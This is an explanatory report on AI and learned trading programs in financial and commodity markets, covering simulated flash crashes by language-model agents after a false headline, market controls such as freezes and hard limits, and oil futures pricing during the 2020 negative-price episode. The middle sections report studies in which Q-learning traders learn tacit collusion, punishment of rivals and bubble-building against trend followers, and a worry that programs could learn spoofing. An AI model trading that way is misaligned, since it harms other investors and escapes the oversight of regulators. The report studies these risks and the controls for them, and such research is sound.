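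Suppose redeeming pays 1, while staying pays 1.25 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, an average of 1.125. An investor program has learned this average correctly and uses a = 0.2. After a single default, its estimate for staying drops to 0.9, which is less than redeeming pays, so it starts to redeem. Redeeming provides no new evidence about staying, so the estimate stays at 0.9 unless the program happens to try staying again. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after someone who touches a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

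The language models compared average payoffs, so default risk hardly affected them. They had difficulty in the middle range, where the right choice depends on what others do. Models with identical instructions made different predictions about the other investors, and only some redeemed. They became more consistent when each received a slightly different private signal about the project instead of its true quality. An investor with a bad signal can infer that others probably have bad signals too, which gives all of them a similar basis for predicting one another.

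These results are compatible with Hansen and Lee's. The excessive redemptions came from Q-learning, which Hansen and Lee did not test, and in both studies the language models mostly reasoned for themselves instead of imitating others. But each purchase in Hansen and Lee's market raises the price and makes it less attractive for others to buy, whereas each redemption from the fund makes it more attractive for others to redeem. An investor in the fund who reasons well therefore still has to guess what everyone else will do. Neither study tested what happens when hundreds of traders get the same bad news.

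### Three models and a false headline

Wang and Saxena (2026) tested this in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*. They first measured how three recent models trade: gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini). Each model answered 324 requests for an order. Each request gave a stock's recent prices and the account's holding of 300 shares, which were either just bought or down 3%. Half also included an unsourced headline reporting that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

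DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the headline, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares. When the researchers replaced the headline with news of a cut in the company's forecast or the resignation of its chief executive, DeepSeek and Luna still sold in most cases.

When only the price changed, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna did not trade. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall when its shares were newly bought, but sometimes sold when they were already losing money.

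Wang and Saxena also tested the models on four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold on a fake press release from 2000 about the technology company Emulex. For a false tweet sent from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, while Luna usually held its shares and replied that the report needed confirmation. Gemini's result came from a version in which "the President" replaced Barack Obama's name. With the name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and in most of the other cases it identified the old hoax. A language-model trader tested on a past crisis may therefore recognise the event from its training data and do much worse in a new one.

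### Why 400 agents are enough

The researchers then built a simulated market for one stock with a true value of exactly $100. Each second, the price moves according to

price change = L × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

where L, the price impact per share, starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when the last minute has been volatile. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price is below $100, and sell in the same way when it is above.

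Each language-model agent manages 300 shares and makes one decision every 240 seconds, with the agents deciding at different moments in this cycle. Wang and Saxena had measured this decision time for TradingAgents, a published system of several cooperating language models. The agents buy or sell with the probabilities measured in the first part of the study, and each agent has a 14 in 15 chance of receiving the headline.

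Wang and Saxena counted any fall of at least 5% below the true value as a flash crash. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the false headline caused one in only 2% of runs, but the share rose to 30% when there were 150 agents and to 92% when there were 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever of the three models the agents used. In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the headline, fell to about $91 once the orders arrived, and recovered within minutes as the value traders bought. In runs with 400 agents, the agents' owners lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings compared with keeping their shares.

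The speed of selling explains much of the fall. For comparison, the researchers simulated an ordinary program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below the true value, so they absorb 200 a second when it is $2.50 below, and the simulated price did fall by 2.6%. Four hundred agents also own 120,000 shares in total, but they sell within 240 seconds. That is 500 shares a second if all of them sell, or about 467 after allowing for those that miss the headline. Value traders would absorb 467 a second when the price is about $5.80 below the true value.

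The average fall with 400 agents was larger than this, at 9.6%. Even 200 agents usually caused a crash, although they sell only about 233 shares a second, probably because of the size of individual orders. A sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by as much as 60 cents in a volatile one, so a few sales within seconds can push the price down before value traders have bought much. When the researchers kept price impact from rising with volatility, 200 agents no longer crashed the market in any run. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders had the same effect. With either change, 400 agents still crashed the market in every run.

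Agents can also worsen a fall they did not start. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the ordinary sell program lowered the price by 6.7% instead of 2.6%. A larger program, which sold 220,000 shares in five minutes to imitate the 2010 crash, lowered the price by 9.2% without agents. Adding 200 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 13.8%. With 400 agents it reached 17.3%, and with 800 it reached 23.7%. Gemini agents made the fall only slightly worse, and Luna agents had no effect because Luna did not trade on prices alone.

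The figures for falls without a headline are less certain, because the researchers had only nine answers from each model for each combination of price change, headline and profit or loss. They drew new sets of nine at random from the original answers to see how much this mattered. For 400 DeepSeek agents, the estimated fall, originally 17.3%, ranged from 15.8% to 18.1%. But the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the ordinary sell program into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%.

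The result for the headline is firmer because Wang and Saxena also ran the market with Luna making each agent's decisions as the market ran. It did this for ten minutes after the headline, using prices that the agents' own sales had already changed. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five runs with 400.

### Freezes, limits and stop-losses

Wang and Saxena tested three controls. A freeze blocks all new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. Hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Both are fixed rules outside the language model, so they take effect without waiting for its next answer. A source check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

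The table shows the average deepest fall, in per cent, with 400 agents. The headline column is for DeepSeek, and the other models' results were within 0.1 percentage points of DeepSeek's.

| Controls | False headline | Sell program, DeepSeek | Sell program, Gemini | 2010-sized crash, DeepSeek | 2010-sized crash, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
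| Agents, no controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 17.3 | 10.8 |
| Freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Hard limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Source check | 0.1 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 17.3 | 10.8 |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| All three | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The freeze provided most of the protection. With hard limits alone, 6% of headline runs still crashed, because the agents sell on the headline before they have lost anything. The source check did nothing against price falls, and its protection against headlines was fragile. When it failed for a random half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Adding the freeze and the hard limits prevented all of these crashes.

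The limits stop an agent from trading but leave it holding its shares. A common alternative is the stop-loss order, which sells automatically once the price falls by a set amount. When the researchers gave the agents stop-losses at the same 3% threshold, the price collapsed by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first forced sales pushed other agents past their own thresholds, which caused more forced sales. The freeze could not help because it did not cover stop-loss orders, and the 2010-sized crash became a collapse in all 150 runs. A stop-loss is sensible for one investor but dangerous when hundreds of investors in the same stock use similar thresholds.

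The freeze also halts agents unnecessarily on quiet days. Judging by the simulator's random noise, its trigger is probably a fall of about 20 cents, which two agents selling at nearly the same time can cause. In an hour without a shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. With the less sensitive freeze and the hard limits together, the price fall in each shock still stayed within 1.5 points of the fall without agents.

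A freeze could also trap investors when the news is true. To test this, Wang and Saxena lowered the stock's real value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and the agents' owners finished 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who kept their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

When DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, they sold into the 2010-sized crash sooner and deepened the fall to 35.9%. With the freeze and hard limits, the fall was again 9.2%.

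The researchers also added Limit Up-Limit Down, a rule that US exchanges use for large stocks. It keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds. In 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, the rule never paused trading, because the average falls along with the price. If a stock drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, its five-minute average is then $96.80 and the bottom of the band is $91.96, so the stock has lost 8% without reaching it. With 400 DeepSeek agents and this rule in force, the price still fell by 8.2%. In the faster 2010-sized crash, the rule paused trading about twice per run and limited the fall to 12.9% instead of 17.3%.

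### How much depends on the assumptions

Real agents would not all take exactly 240 seconds to decide. When each agent's decision cycle was drawn at random between 60 and 600 seconds, the sales spread out and 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents crashed it in 97%. Varied timing therefore raised the number needed for a nearly certain crash from about 200 to about 600.

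A mixture of models helped less. With agents divided equally among Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini, the headline crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400, because all three models sell in response to it. The mixture still reduced the 2010-sized crash with 400 agents from 17.3% to 12.8%, since Luna does not sell just because the price falls. Differences between models may shrink as they improve. Wang and Saxena cite a study by Ross and colleagues in which more capable models acted more alike in a simulated market.

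Giving the agents different investing styles had mixed effects. Wang and Saxena described one fifth of the investors as long-term savers and others as value investors, cautious retirees, day traders or momentum traders, who follow price trends. Savers and value investors held their shares after the headline, so 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in only 4% of runs, though 400 still did so every time. However, the momentum traders caused crashes when prices fell without a headline. Luna agents had been harmless in that case, but with the five styles, 400 of them turned the ordinary sell program into a crash in every run.

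The number of agents needed also depends on the size of the market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the agentic accounts that Robinhood had reported by September 2026. That comparison makes the danger look closer than it is, because each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the stock, while the average Robinhood agentic account held about $1,700 in total. Matching the 1,500 agents' $45 million would take all the money in about 26,000 average accounts, or 18% of the money in all Robinhood agentic accounts, invested in the same stock. Robinhood's default approval step would also spread the sales over a longer time. A small stock that is popular with these customers would be easier to crash than a large one, and the risk will grow if the accounts grow.

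The simulation contains only one asset, so it cannot show a fall spreading from futures to shares, which made the 2010 crash so wide. In a real market, traders who compare linked prices might buy the falling stock or spread the fall to other assets. The agents also trade without borrowed money, so none of them faces a margin call.

Another generous assumption is that the value traders always know the stock is worth $100 and keep buying however far it falls. In 2010, many buyers withdrew. When Wang and Saxena halved the value traders' buying, the 2010-sized crash reached 18.4% without any agents and 31.6% with 400 DeepSeek agents. The assumption would be even less realistic in commodity markets, because the value of a barrel of oil next month depends on storage, shipping and demand that nobody can observe completely. Traders who see oil suddenly fall by 9% may wait to find out whether a refinery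 has closed before they buy.

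## How learned traders can come to collude or manipulate prices

Programs that learn by trading against one another each search for whatever earns them the most. Together they may settle on a pattern that benefits them all at other investors' expense, even though nobody programmed it and they never communicate. Economists call this algorithmic collusion and first studied it in programs that set the prices of goods. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review, cites a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which such programs learned to keep prices high and to punish any program that cut its prices.

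### Two informed traders and a market maker

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether the same thing can happen in trading. In each period of their simulation, a new asset trades and then expires, much like a futures contract on its last day. The market has four kinds of participant:

- Two speculators know what the asset will be worth and decide how much to buy or sell.
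- Noise traders place random orders, for instance because they need cash.
- Uninformed investors buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above, whatever the news.
- A market maker sees the speculators' and noise traders' combined order but cannot tell who placed which part. It sets a price that keeps its own inventory small and is close to its estimate of the asset's value.

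The resulting price is

price = average value + λ × combined order

In the main experiments, the uninformed investors trade 500 units for each dollar of difference from the average, which makes λ about $0.002 per unit.

Suppose the asset is worth $1 more than average. Both speculators want to buy, but each purchase raises the price for both. The table applies the model's formulas to this case, leaving out noise traders.

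| | Speculators' orders | Price rise | Speculators' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 167 each | 67 cents | $55.60 each |
| Cartel | 125 each | 50 cents | $62.50 each |
| One speculator breaks the cartel | 188 and 125 | 63 cents | $70.30 and $46.90 |

When two speculators compete, each considers how its order affects its own costs but ignores how it affects the other's. In a cartel, they consider both and buy less. Cartels are fragile because either member can gain $7.80 in a single period by buying more, which costs the other $15.60.

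Dou and colleagues then replaced the speculators with two Q-learning programs. Each program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, x) for every market state s and order size x. The state consists of the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 price levels, 10 values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

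new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [profit + ρ × highest Q in the next state]

Here α, the weight on the latest result, is 0.01, and ρ, the weight on later profits, is 0.95. At first each program picks order sizes at random, and over time it increasingly picks the size with the highest entry. The rule uses no information about the other program except what shows up in prices and profits. The investor programs in the simulated mutual fund used a simpler version of this rule that left out later profits.

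### Collusion through punishment

When noise traders' orders were tiny, the programs earned about 10% more than competing speculators would. On a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel), their profits were about 0.75. In the example above, that profit level corresponds to orders of about 146 units each and a price rise of 58 cents.

The programs reached this outcome in stages:

1. While both programs choose at random, large orders earn more, so the entries for large orders rise.
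2. Once both programs rely on their tables, they place large orders at the same time. The price moves a long way, profits shrink, and those entries fall.
3. In states where the previous price moved only moderately, small orders eventually have the highest entries. When both programs place small orders, the price again moves moderately, which brings back the same state.
4. After a large price move, large orders still have the highest entries. A program that buys too much therefore sets off a period in which both trade heavily and earn less.

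This last response works as a punishment, although each program only looks up a number. Dou and colleagues tested for this by forcing one trained program to trade more for a single period. That program earned more, and the other lost money. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. They then returned to small orders.

The researchers also disturbed the price with unexpected noise orders. An order worth 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade had no effect on average. Orders worth 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% produced similarly aggressive responses, as one would expect if the programs reacted to a price threshold. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, collusion dropped to zero.

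That last result matters because researchers disagree about what causes algorithmic collusion. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) describes research that attributed pricing programs' high prices and apparent punishments to slow learning and simultaneous experimentation, with no causal link between the prices and the punishments. In Dou and colleagues' quiet market, however, the extra profits disappeared when the programs lost the ability to punish.

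### Collusion through a learning error

In a second set of experiments, noise traders' orders were typically a thousand times larger than in the first. The price now revealed little about what a program's rival had done, and the program no longer responded when the rival traded more. The two programs still earned more than competing speculators would.

The cause resembles the hot stove effect in the mutual fund experiment. Suppose noise traders buy 250 units, which raises the price by another 50 cents. A speculator buying 188 units then pays an extra $94, while one buying 125 units pays an extra $62.50, so luck affects the results of large orders more. Bad luck can make a program stop placing large orders permanently, just as it discouraged investors from staying in the fund. After a run of good luck, by contrast, the program keeps choosing the order, and later results bring its entry back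 down. The errors that last are therefore underestimates, mostly for large orders.

Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning and nickname it "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the punishment strategy. Collusion was strongest when noise was very low or very high, and it generally weakened as the number of speculators rose from two to nine. One possible remedy, limiting a program's memory, could prevent punishments, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make over-pruning worse.

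Both kinds of collusion reduced liquidity, made prices less informative and left them further from the asset's value. The paper measures informativeness by how much the speculators' orders vary compared with the noise traders' orders. In the $1 example, cutting each order from 167 to 146 units lowers this measure by 23%, and the price ends up 42 cents below the asset's value instead of 33.

In the quiet market, each speculator earned about 54 per period on average, and the uninformed investors lost about 108. Competing speculators would have earned about 98 in total, so most of the speculators' profit came from having better information. In the noisy market, the speculators earned about the same, with 88 coming from the uninformed investors and 20 from the noise traders.

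### Bubbles built for trend followers

In these experiments, speculators collude only by trading too little. In a second paper, the same three economists studied programs that push an asset's price away from its value and profit when the price returns. Georgia State University described the paper as a preliminary draft when announcing a talk on it. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank forum, explains that these programs use a more advanced form of Q-learning, which helps them anticipate how today's trades will affect later prices and profits. After good news about the asset, the programs bought together and pushed the price above the asset's value. They then sold to trend-following investors, and the price fell back. Programs with basic Q-learning did not do this.

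A simplified oil market shows where the profit comes from. Suppose oil futures trade at $70, and buying 1,000 contracts raises the price by $1 while selling 1,000 lowers it by $1. Trend followers buy 1,500 contracts once the price rises $1 and sell them once it falls $1 from its peak.

1. Two speculators buy 500 contracts each. The price rises to $71, and they pay $70.50 a barrel on average.
2. The trend followers buy, and the price rises to $72.50.
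3. The speculators sell everything at an average of $72. The price falls to $71.50.
4. The trend followers sell, and the price returns to $70.

The speculators make $1.50 a barrel on a million barrels, or $1.5 million, and the trend followers lose the same amount. Without trend followers, the speculators would have sold at an average of $70.50 and made nothing. They would also have made nothing if other traders had recognised that oil was overpriced and sold 1,500 contracts to the trend followers.

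The abstract of Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026) lists the model's conditions: strong trend following, limits on trading by the arbitrageurs who would normally correct the price, only a few active informed speculators, and speculators' programs that can plan.

Even then, coordination is difficult for two reasons. First, once the price is high, each speculator wants to sell before the other. In the example, the first to sell 500 contracts makes $875,000 and the second only $625,000. Second, if a speculator spoils the plan early, punishment is weak because there may be no large bubble. The simulated programs overcame both problems by learning a more complicated version of the price-trigger strategy. They also learned the reverse strategy, in which speculators push the price down and buy back cheaply.

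### Market makers that competed

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) reports a more reassuring result. The researchers, who had earlier trained market makers against an adversary, this time made learned market makers compete for customers. They trained a "robust" market maker to profit in a market disturbed by an adversary, and a "profit-seeking" one by having it trade against the robust one. They rewarded a "hostile" one for reducing its rival's profit.

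| Market makers | Average profit | Average gap between bid and offer |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, alone | 506 | 4.96 |
| Profit-seeking, alone | 437 | 4.19 |
| Robust and profit-seeking | 193 and 275 | 4.62 |
| Robust and hostile | 81 and 261 | 4.01 |
| Profit-seeking and hostile | 105 and 234 | 3.65 |
| Two profit-seeking | 219 and 223 | 4.24 |

Wang and colleagues found no evidence of collusion between the robust and profit-seeking market makers. The two quoted different prices, and the profit-seeking one won 63% of the trades. The hostile market maker narrowed the gap between bid and offer, which made trading cheaper for customers.

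The last row is less reassuring because two profit-seeking market makers together earned slightly more than one alone and the gap was no narrower, so customers gained nothing from having a second market maker. This doesn't prove collusion, because neither program could respond to the other. Each saw only the price, the time and its own inventory and cash, and had learned against an opponent whose strategy stayed fixed. Wang and colleagues suggest they found no collusion because the price moved at random regardless of the programs' quotes. Their design resembles the experiment in which Dou and colleagues removed the previous price, because in both a program has no signal of what its rival did and cannot learn to punish it.

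Other studies of market makers did find cooperation. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers learned to quote wider bid-ask spreads than competition would produce. In *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022), programs learned to cooperate without communicating in a game where cooperation benefits each player as long as the others cooperate too.

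### From the simulator to a real market

Most of these simulated markets have few traders. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion* notes that earlier studies usually had fewer than 10 learning traders, and often only two to four. A busy futures market has many more, and Dou and colleagues' results suggest that collusion would be harder there.

Training also took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period a second, day and night, that would take about eight months to 1,600 years. Fast markets can shorten this, as *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* points out, but the market would have to stay much the same throughout.

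Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms often train programs in simulators before using them. This solves the problem of time, but the punishment strategy might still fail because rival firms would train their programs separately, and a program might learn to expect a response that its real rival never gives. Over-pruning doesn't require matching strategies, since each program can learn to be too cautious by itself. But it involves no punishment, so a trader without the same bias could place larger orders and take some of the extra profit.

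Results for Q-learning may not apply to language models either, since the two behaved differently in Anand and colleagues' mutual fund experiment. Goldstein argues that experiments on programs are more credible than experiments on people, because a program has no awareness of being in a laboratory. But a program can still behave differently in a real market because the prices and rivals are different. Goldstein also acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Nobody can therefore use market data to check directly how common learned collusion is.

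### Why intent is a poor test

Competition law focuses on agreements, and according to Dou and colleagues, enforcement relies on explicit communication or evidence of shared intent, partly because people find it hard to collude without talking. Two Q-learning programs that collude leave no messages for investigators to find, and each firm can truthfully say that it told its program only to make a profit.

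Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that collusion requires an agreement or intent. This is a reasonable objection to the word "collusion", but other investors lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called. The programs also bought less than the competitive benchmark of 167 units, which already accounts for large traders buying less to avoid driving up their own costs, so that ordinary caution doesn't fully explain the programs' behaviour.

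US manipulation law has a similar difficulty because it tends to require proof of intent. In the oil example, the speculators bought futures and sold them after the price rose. An honest trader who changed their mind would leave the same trading record. Emails or testimony may reveal a human trader's intent, but the designers of a learned program may never have thought of the strategy. In a Future of Life Institute article, computer scientist Michael Wellman worries that programs could learn by themselves to mislead the market, for example by spoofing. Gizmodo reported that the Bank of England has warned of similar risks.

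A firm that notices such a pattern and leaves the program running is easier to blame, because a person knows what the program is doing. This gives firms a reason not to examine their programs too closely.

Goldstein suggests that regulators may have to change their approach. One option is to judge programs by their effects, as the European rule against contributing to disorderly trading already does in part. That could cover a program that creates bubbles. Over-pruning is harder to deal with, because each program trades less than would be profitable, and a regulator can hardly order a firm to buy more. Proving harm would also require an estimate of the competitive price. A formula gives that price in the simulation, but nobody can observe it in a real market.

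### Could it happen in commodities?

The experiments used simulated assets, so applying their results to commodities is an inference. Thin contracts, such as oil for delivery several years ahead, may have only a few regular speculators, which favours collusion. But a single airline's hedge could move the price as much as a rival speculator's trade, so punishment strategies would probably fail. Over-pruning is more plausible because noise encourages it. However, learning in the live market would be very slow, since a contract that trades 500 times a day would take about 160 years to provide 20 million trades.

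Speculators need trend followers to create bubbles, and trend-following funds do trade commodity futures. Funds that respond faster to price changes would be easier to exploit. A slow fund might buy when the 50-day average price rises above the 200-day average. A lasting $1 price rise adds 2 cents a day to the first average and half a cent to the second, so the gap changes by only 1.5 cents a day. Speculators might have to support the price for weeks before this fund bought anything.

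Commodity arbitrage can also fail for physical reasons. When oil for immediate delivery is too cheap compared with futures, a trader can normally buy it, store it and sell it forward, but this is impossible if the storage tanks are full.

These conditions may seldom occur together. Trend followers usually need liquid contracts, which also attract many informed speculators, while thin contracts with few speculators have few trend followers to exploit. The closest match would probably be a medium-sized market with a few well-informed firms and active trend followers. A storage shortage or a wave of margin calls could drive arbitrageurs out of such a market for a few weeks. During those weeks, a program that had learned the strategy in a simulator could start using it, even if it had behaved well in every ordinary month before.

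## How commodity prices and derivatives prices are tied together

Arbitrageurs keep the price of oil futures in line with the price of physical oil. Besides the money and trading account needed for arbitrage in shares, they need a storage tank and a way to move barrels in and out of it, so the two prices can separate when storage or transport runs short.

### What it costs to hold a barrel

The standard formula for the link is

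F = S exp((r + c − y)T)

Here F is the futures price, S is the spot price (the price for immediate delivery) and T is the number of years until delivery. The interest rate is r, and c is the yearly cost of storage as a proportion of the price. The convenience yield, y, is the benefit of having the physical commodity at hand.

Suppose oil costs $100 a barrel, and interest and storage cost 4% and 6% a year. A trader who borrows $100, buys a barrel and stores it for a year will have spent 100 × exp(0.10) = $110.52. If the one-year future trades at $115, the trader can sell the future at the start, deliver the barrel at the end and keep $4.48 without taking any risk. Other traders will do the same, which raises the spot price and lowers the futures price until the profit disappears. The future therefore can't stay far above $110.52 as long as traders can find storage.

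Now suppose the future trades at $90. The owner of a barrel could sell it for $100, earn interest, save the storage cost and buy a barrel back through the future, ending the year $20.52 better off. But only someone who already has oil can easily do this, and a refinery that sells its last stocks may have to shut down if a cargo arrives late. If owners turn down the $20.52, having the oil must be worth at least that much to them. The formula turns this into a yearly rate:

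y = r + c − ln(F/S)/T = 0.04 + 0.06 − ln(0.90) = 0.205, or about 20.5%

According to the theory of storage, this yield depends on how much of the commodity is in stock. When stocks are low, an extra barrel of oil may keep a refinery running, so y is high and oil for immediate delivery costs more than oil for later delivery (backwardation). When stocks are plentiful, holding an extra barrel brings little benefit, so y is close to zero and oil for later delivery costs more (contango).

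Nobody observes y directly. It is whatever remains after the other terms are accounted for, so it absorbs their errors. If storage actually costs 9%, y is 23.5%. If storage costs 6% but the relevant spot price is $103, perhaps because the quoted price is for oil in another place, y is again 23.5%. Some value of y makes the formula fit any pair of positive spot and futures prices, so a good fit is no evidence that the formula is right. Testing it requires outside information, such as whether y rises when inventories fall.

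The spot price is uncertain too. *Black to Negative* (Martin and Birchall, 2020) points out that oil, unlike a share, has no single spot price. Reporting agencies estimate benchmark prices from private deals, or the market derives them from futures prices. In the second case, the spot price S depends partly on the futures price F, so a program that uses the difference between them as a sign of scarcity is partly comparing the futures price with itself.

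The arbitrage between spot and futures prices stops working when storage tanks are full, and the spot price can then fall far below the futures price. When the tanks are empty, nobody can bring next year's oil forward, so the spot price can rise far above the futures price. Location also matters, because a contract for delivery at Cushing depends on the tanks and pipelines there, even if storage is available in Rotterdam.

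### The day oil fell below zero

The May 2020 WTI contract stopped trading on 21 April. Anyone still holding it after that would have to take delivery of oil at Cushing. The pandemic had reduced demand for fuel, and the output cut of 9.7 million barrels a day that oil exporters had agreed would not start until 1 May.

According to the CFTC's interim staff report *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), the tanks at Cushing were about 50% full in mid-March and 76% full on 17 April. That left room for about 18 million barrels, but press reports suggested that companies had already reserved most or all of it.

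The shortage of storage had been visible in futures prices for weeks. On 6 January, oil for May delivery cost 55 cents a barrel more than oil for June delivery. By 17 April it cost $6.76 less. A trader with an empty tank could have bought May oil at $18.27, sold June oil at $25.03 and made 37% in about a month, before costs. Few traders can have had an empty tank, because their trades would have closed the gap.

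When trading for 20 April began, traders still held 108,593 May contracts, 69% more than the average for that stage over the previous year. Producers and merchants, the firms most likely to have storage, held only 14.7% of the reported long positions (contracts to buy), compared with an average of 52.5%. Most of the other holders had to sell before the contract expired. The order book was thin, averaging four contracts at the best bid, half as many as a week earlier.

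The price started the session at $17.73 and fell faster from around noon. At 2:08 p.m. it dropped below zero for the first time since the contract began trading in 1983. It touched −$40.32 at 2:29 and settled at −$37.63. A trader who had bought one contract at the opening price had lost more than $55,000 by settlement. That evening the price rose above zero again.

Martin and Birchall give the closing prices, in dollars a barrel:

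| Delivery month | 17 April | 20 April | 21 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 18.27 | −37.63 | 10.01 |
| June | 25.03 | 20.43 | 11.57 |
| July | 29.42 | 26.28 | 18.69 |
| August | 31.20 | 28.51 | 21.61 |

On 21 April the May oil price recovered by more than $47 while the June price fell by 43%. Contracts for neighbouring months usually move together, so a program trained on that pattern could have predicted that the June price would rise that day.

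*This Week in Petroleum* (2020), a US government bulletin, said that negative commodity prices typically point to high transaction costs and severe limits on infrastructure. This explains why the price was very low, but not why it was −$37 instead of, say, −$5. The CFTC's staff did not identify a root cause, and one of the agency's commissioners criticised them for this, calling their work "incomplete and inadequate" (Berkovitz, 2020, *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*).

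### Can forced selling explain −$37?

Zimbidis and Sircar (2026), in *Negative Oil & Nickel Squeeze*, model the fall with two groups of traders. One group can take delivery, and the other must close its positions first. Let e be the second group's long positions minus its short ones, as a share of all open contracts. Let J be the price of June oil, and B the price May oil would have had if every trader could take delivery. Just before expiry, their model reduces to

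May price = B − e × (J − May price)

The expression in brackets is what it costs a trader to sell May oil and buy June oil instead. The May price appears on both sides because forced selling lowers it, which makes the switch more expensive and lowers the price further. Adding up all the rounds gives

May price = B − [e/(1 − e)] × (J − B)

June oil settled at $20.43, and Zimbidis and Sircar assumed that B was $13.14. The May price would then be $5.85 if e were 50%, zero if e were 64%, and −$37.63 if e were 87%.

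The CFTC's position counts suggest a smaller imbalance. At the start of the session, traders outside the oil business and those too small to report their positions held about 59,200 long contracts and 40,100 short ones. If none of them could take delivery, e was 18%. Some of the remaining long positions belonged to swap dealers, which are banks and other firms that use futures to offset private contracts with clients. Including all the swap dealers' long positions and ignoring their short ones would raise e to about 50%, which is not enough to bring the price to zero.

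Some producers may also have had no room to store oil, and a lower B would reduce the imbalance needed. But Zimbidis and Sircar note that the number of open contracts cannot show who was unable to take delivery. Their model plausibly explains why the price fell and why the fall accelerated, but the 87% was chosen to reproduce the settlement price, much as y is in the carry formula. With its signs reversed, the model also covers traders who must buy, as in the 2022 nickel squeeze.

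### Programs that assumed positive prices

The standard way to price options on futures, the Black model, multiplies today's price by a random factor:

price at expiry = F × exp(σ√T Z − σ²T/2)

Here σ is the yearly volatility and Z is a random number from a normal distribution. An exponential is always positive, so the model gives oil no chance of falling below zero, and a put with a fixed price of zero is worth nothing. The older Bachelier model adds a random amount in dollars instead:

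price at expiry = F + s√T Z

If oil costs $20 and the standard deviation of its price at expiry (s√T) is $10, the chance of a negative price is 2.3%. The same put is then worth about 8.5 cents a barrel, or $85 per contract. A firm using the Black model would have sold it for almost nothing.

The exchange's clearinghouse, CME Clearing (2020), had announced on 8 April 2020 that it might switch to the Bachelier model if WTI settled between $8 and $11 in any month. The May contract skipped this range, settling at $18.27 on Friday 17 April and −$37.63 on Monday 20 April. The new model took effect on 22 April, two days after this first negative settlement (CME Clearing, *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model*, 2020). CME Clearing set the return to the earlier models for 31 August (*Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology*, 2020). ICE, a rival exchange, also used the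 Bachelier model for a time (*The additive Bachelier model with an application to the oil option market*, 2025).

Martin and Birchall considered the rush to the Bachelier model a poor answer, because it allows negative prices without explaining their cause. They modelled a barrel as an asset that always has a positive value, combined with a liability that grows very large when nobody can store the oil. On 21 April, June oil traded at $11.57, which their fitted model split into an asset worth $20.42 and a liability of $8.85. To match the market price of a June put with a strike price of $5, the Black model needed a volatility above 1,000%, while theirs needed about 109%.

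The convenience yield is usually estimated from the logarithms of prices for neighbouring months, so this method fails when one of the prices is negative. Even on 21 April, when both prices were positive, June and July oil prices implied a yield of about −515% a year. Martin and Birchall used the asset values instead and obtained −136%. This estimate looks more reasonable partly because several sets of parameters fitted the option prices about equally well, and they chose among them by penalising large differences between months.

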